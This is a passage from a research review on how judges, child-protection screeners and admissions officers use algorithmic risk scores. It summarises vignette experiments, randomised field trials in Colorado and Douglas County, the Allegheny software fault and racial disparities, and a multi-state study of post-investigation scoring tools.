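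In the loan cases, the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but refusals stayed at about 22% or 23%. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants who saw the score were about twice as likely to refuse the loan as those who didn't. In the simulation, refusals fell to 14.9% when the score changed only participants' risk estimates. Including the change in how participants weighed risk raised refusals by 8.3 points, to 23.2%.

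The loan result has another possible explanation. Predictors earned a bonus for accuracy and had to enter a number next to the model's. Deciders did neither, so they may have taken less notice of the score and kept refusing loans at the old rate, which would look like greater caution. The evidence from the jail decisions is stronger because the score clearly changed what those participants did.

### Judges reading the same case

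In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran a similar test on 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read about one person convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a fairly poor casual building worker who had left high school early or a better-off computer technician with a degree. Half the judges also received a risk assessment, which was the same for both men.

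Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the share of judges who chose jail or prison:

| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges first treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the assessment led them to see it as a sign of future crime. This fits Green and Chen's finding that a score can change how people weigh the facts. The average imprisonment rate across the two defendants was about 53% in both rows, so that figure alone would suggest that the assessment had no effect.

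With about 85 judges in each group, each percentage could be off by around 10 points, but chance would not easily explain so large a reversal. The researchers chose a moderate-to-high-risk case that could reasonably be decided either way. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges know much more about the defendant.

### From written cases to real ones

Judges took part in that study, but none of these experiments used caseworkers, parole commissioners or admissions readers. Half of the assessments in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took 10 seconds or less, whereas a Douglas County team spends an average of 12 minutes on a report. Around 900 of the 1,438 people who tried that survey failed a check of whether they were reading the cases.

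An online participant who makes a mistake loses a few cents, while a hotline screener who closes a report on a child in danger may have to explain it to a supervisor or an inquiry. Having to explain the decision could make the screener study the file more carefully, or follow a high score because doing so is easier to defend. Workload matters too, because a county that investigates more families has less time for each, whereas Green and Chen's participants could approve every loan without using up a budget.

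Real decisions also depend on aims that a prediction task leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues found that Pennsylvania judges in drug cases had jailed or imprisoned 68% of people charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47% and 45%. Someone who predicted rearrest perfectly would not have reproduced those sentences.

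The biggest difference between these experiments and practice may be the information people have. A vignette usually contains only facts from the records, most of which the model has already used. Participants had almost none of the extra knowledge that is a caseworker's main advantage over a score, so it is not surprising that the model predicted better than they did. But vignettes also leave out the irrelevant and misleading details that fill a real file, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and those details are a major source of people's errors.

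Field experiments have found weaker effects. For example, in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of two scores admissions officers saw on 19,545 real applications and found little difference in who got in.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged well beyond risk scores and included medical diagnosis and sorting images. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help.

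On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose between fixed options, as a screener or parole board does. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which agrees with the experiments on risk scores. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any single system.

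The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining the two improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite researchers who used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. In classifying bird pictures, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

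Predicting rearrest from a written profile is more like the hotel-review task, because the model alone is usually more accurate than people alone. In such tasks, people with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.74 standard deviations. That comparison is the relevant one for an agency that must keep a person in charge, if it cares mainly about accuracy and its staff use the score as the participants used the AI.

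In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Three experiments instead divided the task in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to people. Those combinations did better on average than either people or AI alone, but with so few results, the gain could easily be due to chance.

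## Randomised trials with working professionals

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment inside an agency by randomly choosing which real cases come with a score. Staff then decide those cases with all the information they normally have, and researchers use official records to see what happened afterwards. Few agencies have agreed to such trials, and most of the trials that exist measure what staff decided rather than whether anyone was better off.

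### How the Colorado trial worked

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. As in Douglas County, teams meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Each team has about five members, drawn from a pool of about 170 staff, and must decide unanimously. The teams chose to investigate about 30% of reports.

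The tool came from the research centre that built the Allegheny and Douglas County tools. It scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, and has an AUC of 0.76. As in Douglas County, the score summarises the family's past and does not take the new allegation into account. The chance of removal is less than 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a child who scores 15 and 48% for a child who scores 20.

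The first time someone reported a household during the trial, software randomly assigned that household to have a score available or not. The assignment stayed the same for any later reports. When a team looked up a household in the control group, the screen showed no score and the team continued its discussion as usual. Staff knew about the trial.

Managers encouraged staff to use the score but did not require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the children who had one. Grimon and Mills compare all the children whose teams could see a score with those whose teams could not, whether or not anyone looked. This keeps the comparison fair, because teams that choose to look may differ from teams that don't. But it probably understates the effect of reading a score.

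Before the trial, staff practised on examples that showed why they could not decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family's score is low because it has no history. A family with a long history may score 20, but the county should not investigate if the new report alleges nothing that meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

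### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills used statewide records of hospital visits up to June 2022 to find out whether children became safer. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can lead to a medical examination. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | No score | Score available | Change | p-value |
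|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | 474 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | 132 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | 121 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | 45 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | 10 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | 10 | −16% | 0.59 |

(One visit can count in several rows.)

All six rates fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The best estimate for injuries is 34 fewer visits per 1,000 children, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer to three more. The true fall could therefore be about twice the estimated 21%, or there could be no fall.

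The evidence is somewhat stronger for the six categories combined. Grimon and Mills converted each one to standard deviations and averaged them into a "harm index". The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children with a score available (p = 0.046). Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the others, a gap about nine times as large.

Much of the effect came from the children with the most hospital visits. About 1.5% of the control group were in the worst 1% of all children on the index, compared with 0.6% of those with a score available, a difference of roughly 20 children. Some children in the worst 1% were as much as 29 standard deviations above the average, so a few of them could account for much of the overall result.

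Grimon and Mills registered their plans in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' trials. They added detailed hospital categories in September 2022, after the trial ended but before the hospital records arrived, so it is less likely that they picked categories because the results looked good. But they did not say in advance how they would combine the categories, or that they would look at the worst 1%. When they tried combining the categories in other ways, the p-values ranged from 0.045 to 0.10.

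Some registered outcomes hardly changed. Callers reported 61% of children in the control group again, compared with an estimated 59% in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no clear change in removals either, but the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change.

For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, staff tried to look it up but couldn't because of a fault in the system. These children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the improvement came from seeing the score. But there were too few of them for this to be strong evidence, and the result is also compatible with an improvement of 0.05.

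### Which families the teams investigated

Teams with a score did not investigate more families than teams without one, nor did they investigate high-scoring children more often. The investigation rate was almost the same at every score in both groups. Looking only at investigation rates would therefore suggest that the tool had no effect.

Grimon and Mills found the change by looking at the children whom teams had screened out. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, so if the screened-out children in one group later came to less harm, its teams had probably screened in more of the children in danger. With a score available, screened-out children had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, though this difference also falls just short of statistical significance. Some of these families received voluntary services, but having the score did not measurably change how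 many.

Investigators' findings are consistent with this result. They found an injury on about 6% of the children they visited in the control group and 11% in the other group. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they probably did not just look harder when it was high.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score could improve choices without staff following it because it saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The share of discussion notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. These changes are small, and some of the extra mentions of history may come from teams talking about the score itself.

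The gains came mostly in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. In simpler cases, the score made almost no difference to later harm. This fits the idea that the score freed up attention, but Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think about the family's history.

Staff may also have been judging who would benefit from a visit, as the decision rule in the theory section requires. During the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little. The trial did not measure how much each family gained from an investigation, so this is an interpretation.

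### Results for Black children and other groups

The county's records listed only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, as Black. In the control group, Black children were about 20 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated, after adjusting for their scores. Having a score available cut the gap by an estimated 13 points, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way.

The change looks larger among children with below-median scores. In this group, the gap between Black and other children was 43 points without the score in the regression results (the paper's text gives 60), and it almost disappeared when staff had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

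That result depends on very small groups, one of which may have had as few as 23 children. It was no longer statistically significant when Grimon and Mills added hospital records of race. It was also not significant in their preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting children at the median. The reduction may be real, but a trial in a county with a larger Black population would test it much better.

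The harm index also improved more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for other children. The estimated gaps shrank by 55% to 82%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. For Black children, the p-value was 0.55, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the gap in harm changed.

### Estimating the score's performance alone

No part of the trial used the score alone to decide whether to investigate a child. State law would not have allowed that, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

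For the children in the control group, the researchers compared this rule with what the teams had done. Where the two agreed, the child's outcome was already known. Where a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, they assumed that leaving the child alone would have done no harm, which favours the score. Where the rule would have investigated a child whom the team had left alone, they tried a range of figures for how much an investigation might help.

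Staff with the score did better than the score alone unless an investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. But the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result supports. A more cautious reading is that the score alone did not clearly do better than staff who had it, even under an assumption that favoured the score.

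In the exercise, following the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff chose to investigate without it. This finding doesn't depend on any assumption about how much an investigation helps.

Grimon and Mills also considered a rule like Allegheny's default for high scores. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, screened-out children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the index was about 0.1 above average. Such a default might therefore have caught children whom staff missed without the score, but added little once staff could see it. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.07, so the county could not be sure that the default's value depended on whether staff saw the score.

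### Changes between versions and the developers' role

In an earlier version of *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) reported that injuries fell by 29% and the harm index by 0.06 standard deviations. The 2026 version gives 21% and 0.05 for the same number of children. In that version, the index fell by 0.06 among children first reported in the trial's first year, who had longer to show an effect, so a change in which children they counted may explain part of the difference.

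Grimon and Mills also corrected two other results. In an earlier draft, they found that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. This result came from including 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting, where staff did not use the tool. They also reported strong statistical evidence that gaps in harm between groups had narrowed, but that evidence came from a software error. In the 2025 version they state that the tool reduced these gaps, while in the 2026 version they call the evidence suggestive.

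Rhema Vaithianathan and the research centre that built the tool ran the trial's random assignment and supplied the scores. The study is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped build Allegheny's tool. A Princeton research centre paid for the trial, and Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. The main outcomes came from the state's hospital association, a useful safeguard because the developers did not produce those records.

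The research centre accidentally overwrote some children's random assignments, so Grimon and Mills left out 238 children. When the centre tried to fix the error, it moved 80 children in the analysis from the control group to the group with scores. In a deliberately pessimistic check on the effect of these switches, the fall in the harm index was 0.041 and the p-value rose to 0.10. The mistakes probably did not create the result, but it is statistically fragile.

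### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County and had not helped to develop the tool. The county randomly chose which teams, rather than which families, would have the score. The meeting recordings described earlier came from this trial.

Randomising teams works well for studying their immediate decisions, but less well for comparing later outcomes. A family whose first report went to a team without the score might get a team with it the next time. If half the teams had the score, a family with three reports would have a seven-in-eight chance of getting such a team at least once. The two groups of families therefore gradually become more alike, which makes any difference in the children's later safety harder to detect.

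The effects were small. According to Grimon and Mills, Fitzpatrick and her colleagues found that teams with the score had slightly shorter discussions and that there was some change in investigation rates. Eiermann and colleagues add that these teams were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports but did not treat low-risk ones differently. They think staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a safe family.

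Disruption from the pandemic and the way Douglas County assigned teams left its trial with too little statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes. Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Even in the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills estimated a 73% chance of detecting the injury effect they found, using a more lenient test than usual. A trial with less power could easily miss an effect of that size, so Douglas County's results do not show that the score failed to protect children.

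### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee and colleagues studied whether a college applicant's chances depend on which of two equally accurate models produces the score. They studied this at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made test scores optional and was receiving more applications. It wanted a score to help staff decide which files to read first and to catch strong applicants they might overlook.

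The score was based on the university's past admissions decisions and predicted whether an applicant would be admitted, not whether they would enrol. Officers saw a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to be admitted. The score had no cut-off, and officers made every final decision by holistic review.

Both models used the same information, including grades, courses, essays and activities. One was trained on applicants from 2020–21 and the other on applicants from 2019–20 and 2020–21. When tested on early applicants from the year of the trial, they had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles. For those applicants, the average gap was about two deciles.

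The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the officers saw for each applicant. Both scores came from models the university could reasonably have used, so the researchers did not have to give real applicants falsely low scores, which would have been unethical.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Among these, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, 95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1) could easily be due to chance.

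But a small difference in percentage points can matter when a university admits so few people. At the top of that interval, showing the higher score would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The trial therefore rules out a large effect in percentage points, but not one large enough to matter to applicants. Lee and colleagues also looked separately at 3,561 applicants whom at least one model had placed in the top two deciles, where admission was more likely. The difference in this group was about half a percentage point, also well within what chance could produce.

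Larger gaps between the two scores did not have larger effects, as they should have if officers were following the score. With a gap of three deciles, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants when it showed the higher score and 1.6% when it showed the lower one. With a gap of five, the effect reversed, and the rates were 0.4% and 4.7%. (These figures are recalculated from the paper's admission rates because its table reverses some signs.) It is hard to see why officers would follow the score at one gap and go against it at the other.

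The trial had no group without scores, so it cannot show what the university gained or lost by using them. Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this would have been true even if officers had ignored the scores, because the models were trained on earlier decisions about similar applicants. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them as a rough guide and ignored differences of a decile or two. Lee and colleagues point out that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

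The result is still reassuring about predictive multiplicity, because the arbitrary choice of model did not have a large effect on who got in at this university. The same might not be true in Allegheny County, where the score can set the default decision.

### College advising and bail

In another trial, at Georgia State University, advisers received predictions about students and decided for themselves how to help. Lee and colleagues report that Kara Schechtman and her colleagues estimated that in about two-thirds of interventions, advisers plausibly targeted particular students using information the algorithm lacked. Students' outcomes also varied with the adviser's style.

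This is some of the best evidence that professionals have extra knowledge that could let them improve on a score. But the two-thirds figure describes how advisers seem to have chosen whom to help. It does not show that two-thirds of the interventions worked, or that advisers chose better with the prediction than they would have without it. Advising also differs from a parole hearing, because an adviser who helps a student unnecessarily has mostly just lost time.

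Kosuke Imai and his colleagues analysed an experiment that randomly varied whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the defendants behaved afterwards.

The trial's main weakness, as Grimon and Mills note, is that it evaluated only one judge. More cases would help estimate that judge's habits more precisely, but would not show how other judges respond. An overall effect near zero could also result from changes that cancel out, such as more releases of low-risk defendants and fewer of high-risk ones.

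Bail trials also have the selective labels problem, which random assignment does not remove. Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and their colleagues proposed handling this by calculating the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Grimon and Mills used a similar approach to estimate how Colorado's score would have performed alone.

### Why the results differ

The trials measured different things. In Colorado, the apparent benefit was in children's hospital records, while the investigation rate did not change. The admissions trial recorded only who got in, not whether the university had chosen well, so it would not have detected an improvement in admissions officers' choices if the score had not also changed how often they followed it.

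The scores also helped staff in different ways. Colorado's score summarised records that took time to search, while the team assessed the new allegation themselves. The admissions models predicted officers' decisions using much of the same file the officers were about to read, so officers had less to learn from them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gain most from combining their judgement with AI when they are better judges than the AI on their own, and Colorado's staff knew a great deal that the score left out.

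Differences in the tools' design cannot fully explain the different results, because Douglas County's tool was almost the same as the one in the larger Colorado trial. Douglas County's trial may have been too small and too disrupted to detect a similar benefit. The larger trial may also have overestimated the benefit. When a trial has limited power, statistically significant estimates tend to be inflated by chance, which is a particular concern for the 60% fall in the share of children with extreme harm.

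The Colorado result may not apply to agencies that work differently. The trial county's population is 92% white, and its screen-in rate of 30% is well below the national average. Teams also make the decisions there, unlike in Allegheny. Larger teams seemed to narrow some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but chance or other differences between the teams could explain this.

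None of these trials can show how people will use a score after several years. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a study of a large western county without random assignment, found that a similar tool had small effects on screening that faded over time. Staff may lose interest in a score, or come to depend on it and stop checking the history themselves. Grimon and Mills saw no sign of growing dependence over the 17 months they studied, but they do not know what happened afterwards.

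### Parole boards and enrolment scores

Neither Grimon and Mills nor Lee and colleagues mention a randomised trial with a parole board, or one that tested a prediction of enrolment, although both review earlier field studies of people working with algorithms. Such trials may exist, but the ones described here give no direct evidence about parole scores or enrolment predictions, which are among the scores that agencies and colleges use most. The bail trial is the closest to parole, but it concerns a judge's decisions about people who have not yet been convicted.

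A parole board could run a trial by showing the score at a randomly chosen half of its hearings. Comparing the two halves would show whether the score changed how many people the board released and how many of all the applicants were later arrested. It would not show whether the people the board refused would have been arrested if released.

Enrolment would be much easier to study. A college could randomly choose which admitted students' files show the predicted probability of enrolling, or which students receive an award based on it. It would know within months who had enrolled, but would have to follow the students for several years to find out whether the awards helped them graduate or only brought in more tuition.

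## Records of child-protection decisions after a score was introduced

Most agencies have all their staff start using a score on the same day, so there is no group without it for comparison. Researchers then have to use the agency's records to work out what the score changed. The simplest method is to compare decisions before and after the launch. If a county investigated 50% of reports one year and 44% the next, the score may be the reason, but so may a new law, a new manager or a change in who calls the hotline.

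A second group that the score could not affect makes the comparison stronger. Suppose staff had no score for another type of report, and the share of those reports they investigated fell from 50% to 48% over the same two years. Subtracting that 2-point fall from the 6-point fall leaves 4 points that the score might explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to.

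In Allegheny County, a software fault caused screeners to see wrong scores for real families, creating a comparison that no agency would approve as an experiment.

### Allegheny's software fault

For many months after the county launched its tool in August 2016, the software read some facts about families as zero when the true value was higher. Several earlier reports about a child, for instance, might count as none. The score on the screen was therefore often too low and sometimes too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct facts in the county's databases. The county later recalculated what the scores should have been. (Published accounts disagree about when the fault ended, giving December 2017 or February 2019.)

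Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova were the first to study the fault, in 2020. According to a summary by Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow a score that was wrong.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated scores displayed too low from those displayed too high, using 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Among reports with the same displayed score, screeners screened in those whose score was too low 27 percentage points more often than those whose score was correct. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The difference fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month.

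Screeners did much less about scores that were too high. They screened in these reports about 2 percentage points less often than reports for which the same score was correct, or 4 percentage points less often after the adjustments. A family whose score was wrongly raised to 16 was therefore almost as likely to be investigated as a family whose correct score was 16. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a safe family, and may find inflated scores harder to spot.

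These results do not show that screeners noticed the errors, because a screener who ignored the score and read the family's history would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. Either way, staff still used the other information they had when a score was too low. Their response to inflated scores looks more like automation bias, unless most of those errors were too small to matter.

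Staff also corrected less when the high-risk default applied. Among those 1,494 reports, a score that was too low raised the screen-in rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with about 14 among other reports. This is partly because a displayed score of 18 or more can be at most two points too low.

Experience made no clear difference to these corrections. Cheng and Chouldechova counted screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it, and as junior if they started after the launch and had handled at least 300. When a score was too low and no default applied, senior and temporary staff raised their screen-in rates by 14 points and junior staff by 15.

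Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely in general. In 28,736 reports up to the end of 2019, a score ten points higher was associated with a chance of investigation that was 8 percentage points higher with a senior screener and 11 points higher with a junior one, for otherwise similar reports. Senior staff also screened in more reports at every score. That may reflect their experience, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give senior staff the more complex cases. The similar corrections by junior and senior staff offer some reassurance to agencies that fear new staff who have never worked without a score will be unable to question it.

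### Staff decisions and the score alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a separate group led by Hao-Fei Cheng (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined what would have happened if Allegheny had chosen which reports to investigate by score alone. They took reports from August 2016 to May 2018 and applied a hypothetical rule that every report with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. They used the corrected scores and left out reports on which staff had no choice.

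| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (from January 2015) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |

The gap under the hypothetical rule is more than twice the gap in staff's actual decisions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the disparity in the score's recommendations. The totals support that conclusion, but this does not mean that staff were more lenient towards Black families than towards white families with similar recommendations.

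Calculations from the paper's totals show how often staff overrode the rule. When the rule recommended investigating, staff screened out 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. When it recommended not investigating, they screened in 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. Under both recommendations, staff were somewhat more likely to investigate a Black child. The overall gap still shrank because staff overrode the rule so often for both groups. If they had overridden it at the same rates for both, the gap would have fallen further, to about 5 percentage points. Black children may have had higher scores or more serious allegations within each category, so the difference in override rates does not necessarily mean staff were biased.

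The size of the racial gap also depends on the cut-off, and 15 produces the second-largest gap among cut-offs from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen labelled scores from 15 upwards as high-risk and because about as many children would then be investigated as under staff decisions. At every cut-off they tried, the gap was larger under the score alone than under staff decisions, but nobody had proposed any of these rules, and the county says it never uses the tool to automate decisions.

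In July 2021, the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff said they corrected for what the score left out, especially the current allegation. One screener expected a high score for a family with many earlier reports, and the software gave it a 20. The screener still wanted to close the report, because the child was already locked up and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another screener planned to override a low-risk message because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine.

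Nine of the 13 also thought the score was too high for families with a long record of public services and too low for families without one. A caseworker gave the example of parents with private insurance, whose therapy visits never appear in the county's files. The county has replied that, for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families. It dropped benefit records from the model in 2018, but other public records, such as those on mental-health treatment, could still have the effect staff described.

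Five caseworkers said that they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said that they did not consider race at all, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff gave these explanations three years after the decisions in the data, when they were using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown them figures on the gap before asking about it, so the answers may partly be attempts to explain a result they had just learned.

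The score was more accurate than staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But they had to judge the decisions the score would have made by what happened after the decisions staff actually made, and an investigation can itself change what happens next. Staff also said they were trying to find out whether the child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the house or the parents were on drugs, rather than to predict removal.

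### Allegheny before and after the tool

The racial gap in the staff's own decisions fell slightly after the launch, from 11.3 points to 9.0. Cheng and colleagues do not attribute this to the tool, because other policies were also changing and the mix of reports may have shifted.

The county had commissioned an independent evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, published in 2019. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and measures how far later results depart from it. Cheng and colleagues report that the evaluators found the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate, may have made decisions to screen out slightly less accurate, and did not lower the number of investigations. It narrowed the racial gap in who was investigated but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that accuracy improved mainly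 for white children, and that the 17-month follow-up gave the evaluators little statistical power to detect effects.

Rittenhouse and colleagues had far more data, with 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that screeners could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports that named at least one Black child 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

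Most of the change came from scores of 18 to 20, where the default is to investigate. The gap in that band fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the default left less room for individual bias. Their figures for 29 regular screeners fit this explanation, because a few had treated the two groups very differently before the launch and such large differences became rarer afterwards. Over all scores, the gap dropped sharply in the launch year but then grew again, and the improvement lasted only among high scores.

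The researchers next looked at removals within three months of a report. Before the tool, reports about Black children led to a removal 3.7 percentage points more often, and this gap fell by 1.9 points afterward. For this outcome, they could also use difference-in-differences, with reports of abuse as the comparison group, because the law requires the county to investigate those reports whatever the score. This gave an estimated fall of 1.7 points, plus or minus about 1.8. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families screeners send to them.

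Screeners could have narrowed the gap by missing more children in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as missed if screeners closed it and a child named in it was removed from home within six months. The share of missed reports fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell by 18% in both groups.

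The fall in missed reports is weaker evidence of better screening than it looks, because the county may have been removing fewer children in general. The same table implies that removals after abuse reports, which the score could not affect, also fell over this period, by about 25% for white children and 20% for Black children. With fewer removals overall, fewer closed reports would end in one even if screeners had not improved. The fall in missed reports came mainly from high scores, as one would expect from the default, but a general decline in removals would also show up mostly there, because that is where removals are most common. Unconfirmed investigations are better evidence of improvement, because they fell among other reports while becoming more common among abuse reports.

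Two of the three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data-analysis advice. The third author, Katherine Rittenhouse, has no such role. The authors disclose this. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data, so outsiders could check the results.

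### A million investigations in 121 counties

Some agencies use a score after an investigation has begun. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 1,028,074 investigations in 121 counties across eight states that adopted such tools. In 116 of the counties, the tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, from the organisation Eckerd. It predicts whether the agency will confirm another case of maltreatment of the same child within 12 months. When the predicted chance is above 50%, the caseworker usually re-examines the evidence from home visits and a supervisor usually reviews the file independently.

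Eiermann matched each child investigated in the year after the score was introduced with children from the year before who were close in age and had the same county, race, gender, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment. This removes differences in those recorded facts, but not in anything the records omit.

After the tools were introduced, the share of cases in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Nationally they confirm about one case in five, so this is a relative fall of roughly 4%. The estimated fall was statistically significant for Black children (0.8 points) and Hispanic children (1.2 points), but not for white children (0.5 points). The estimates for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, so they do not show that the tools affected these two groups differently, although Eiermann interprets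 the results as a reduction concentrated among minorities.

The checks give further reason for caution about the results by race. When Eiermann left out the two months on either side of adoption, the fall for Black children disappeared and confirmations for white children rose by 1.0 point. He also ran a placebo test, which set each county's adoption date a year too early and so should have found no change. It found none overall, but confirmations for Hispanic children rose by 1.3 points, evidently for reasons other than the tool. The overall fall is more secure, since it appeared in most checks, including one that looked for a sudden change around the adoption date.

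Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk. Eiermann could not obtain the real scores, so he estimated risk with his own model, mainly from earlier maltreatment and reports of neglect. Children in the top tenth were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance, and he concludes that the tools increased intervention among poor children. This evidence is indirect, because he did not estimate the effect on poor children separately. The changes in the ten risk groups also average to a small rise, which is hard to reconcile with the estimated fall for all children. Matching children separately within each group may have caused this discrepancy, but the discrepancy makes the figures for each group less reliable.

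The tools did not seem to achieve their main aim of preventing further maltreatment. Repeat confirmations within a year rose by 1.3 points, but they rose by the same amount in the placebo test, so the tools probably did not cause the rise. First confirmations fell, but this is hard to judge because investigators may have made fewer false findings of abuse or dismissed more true allegations when the score was low.

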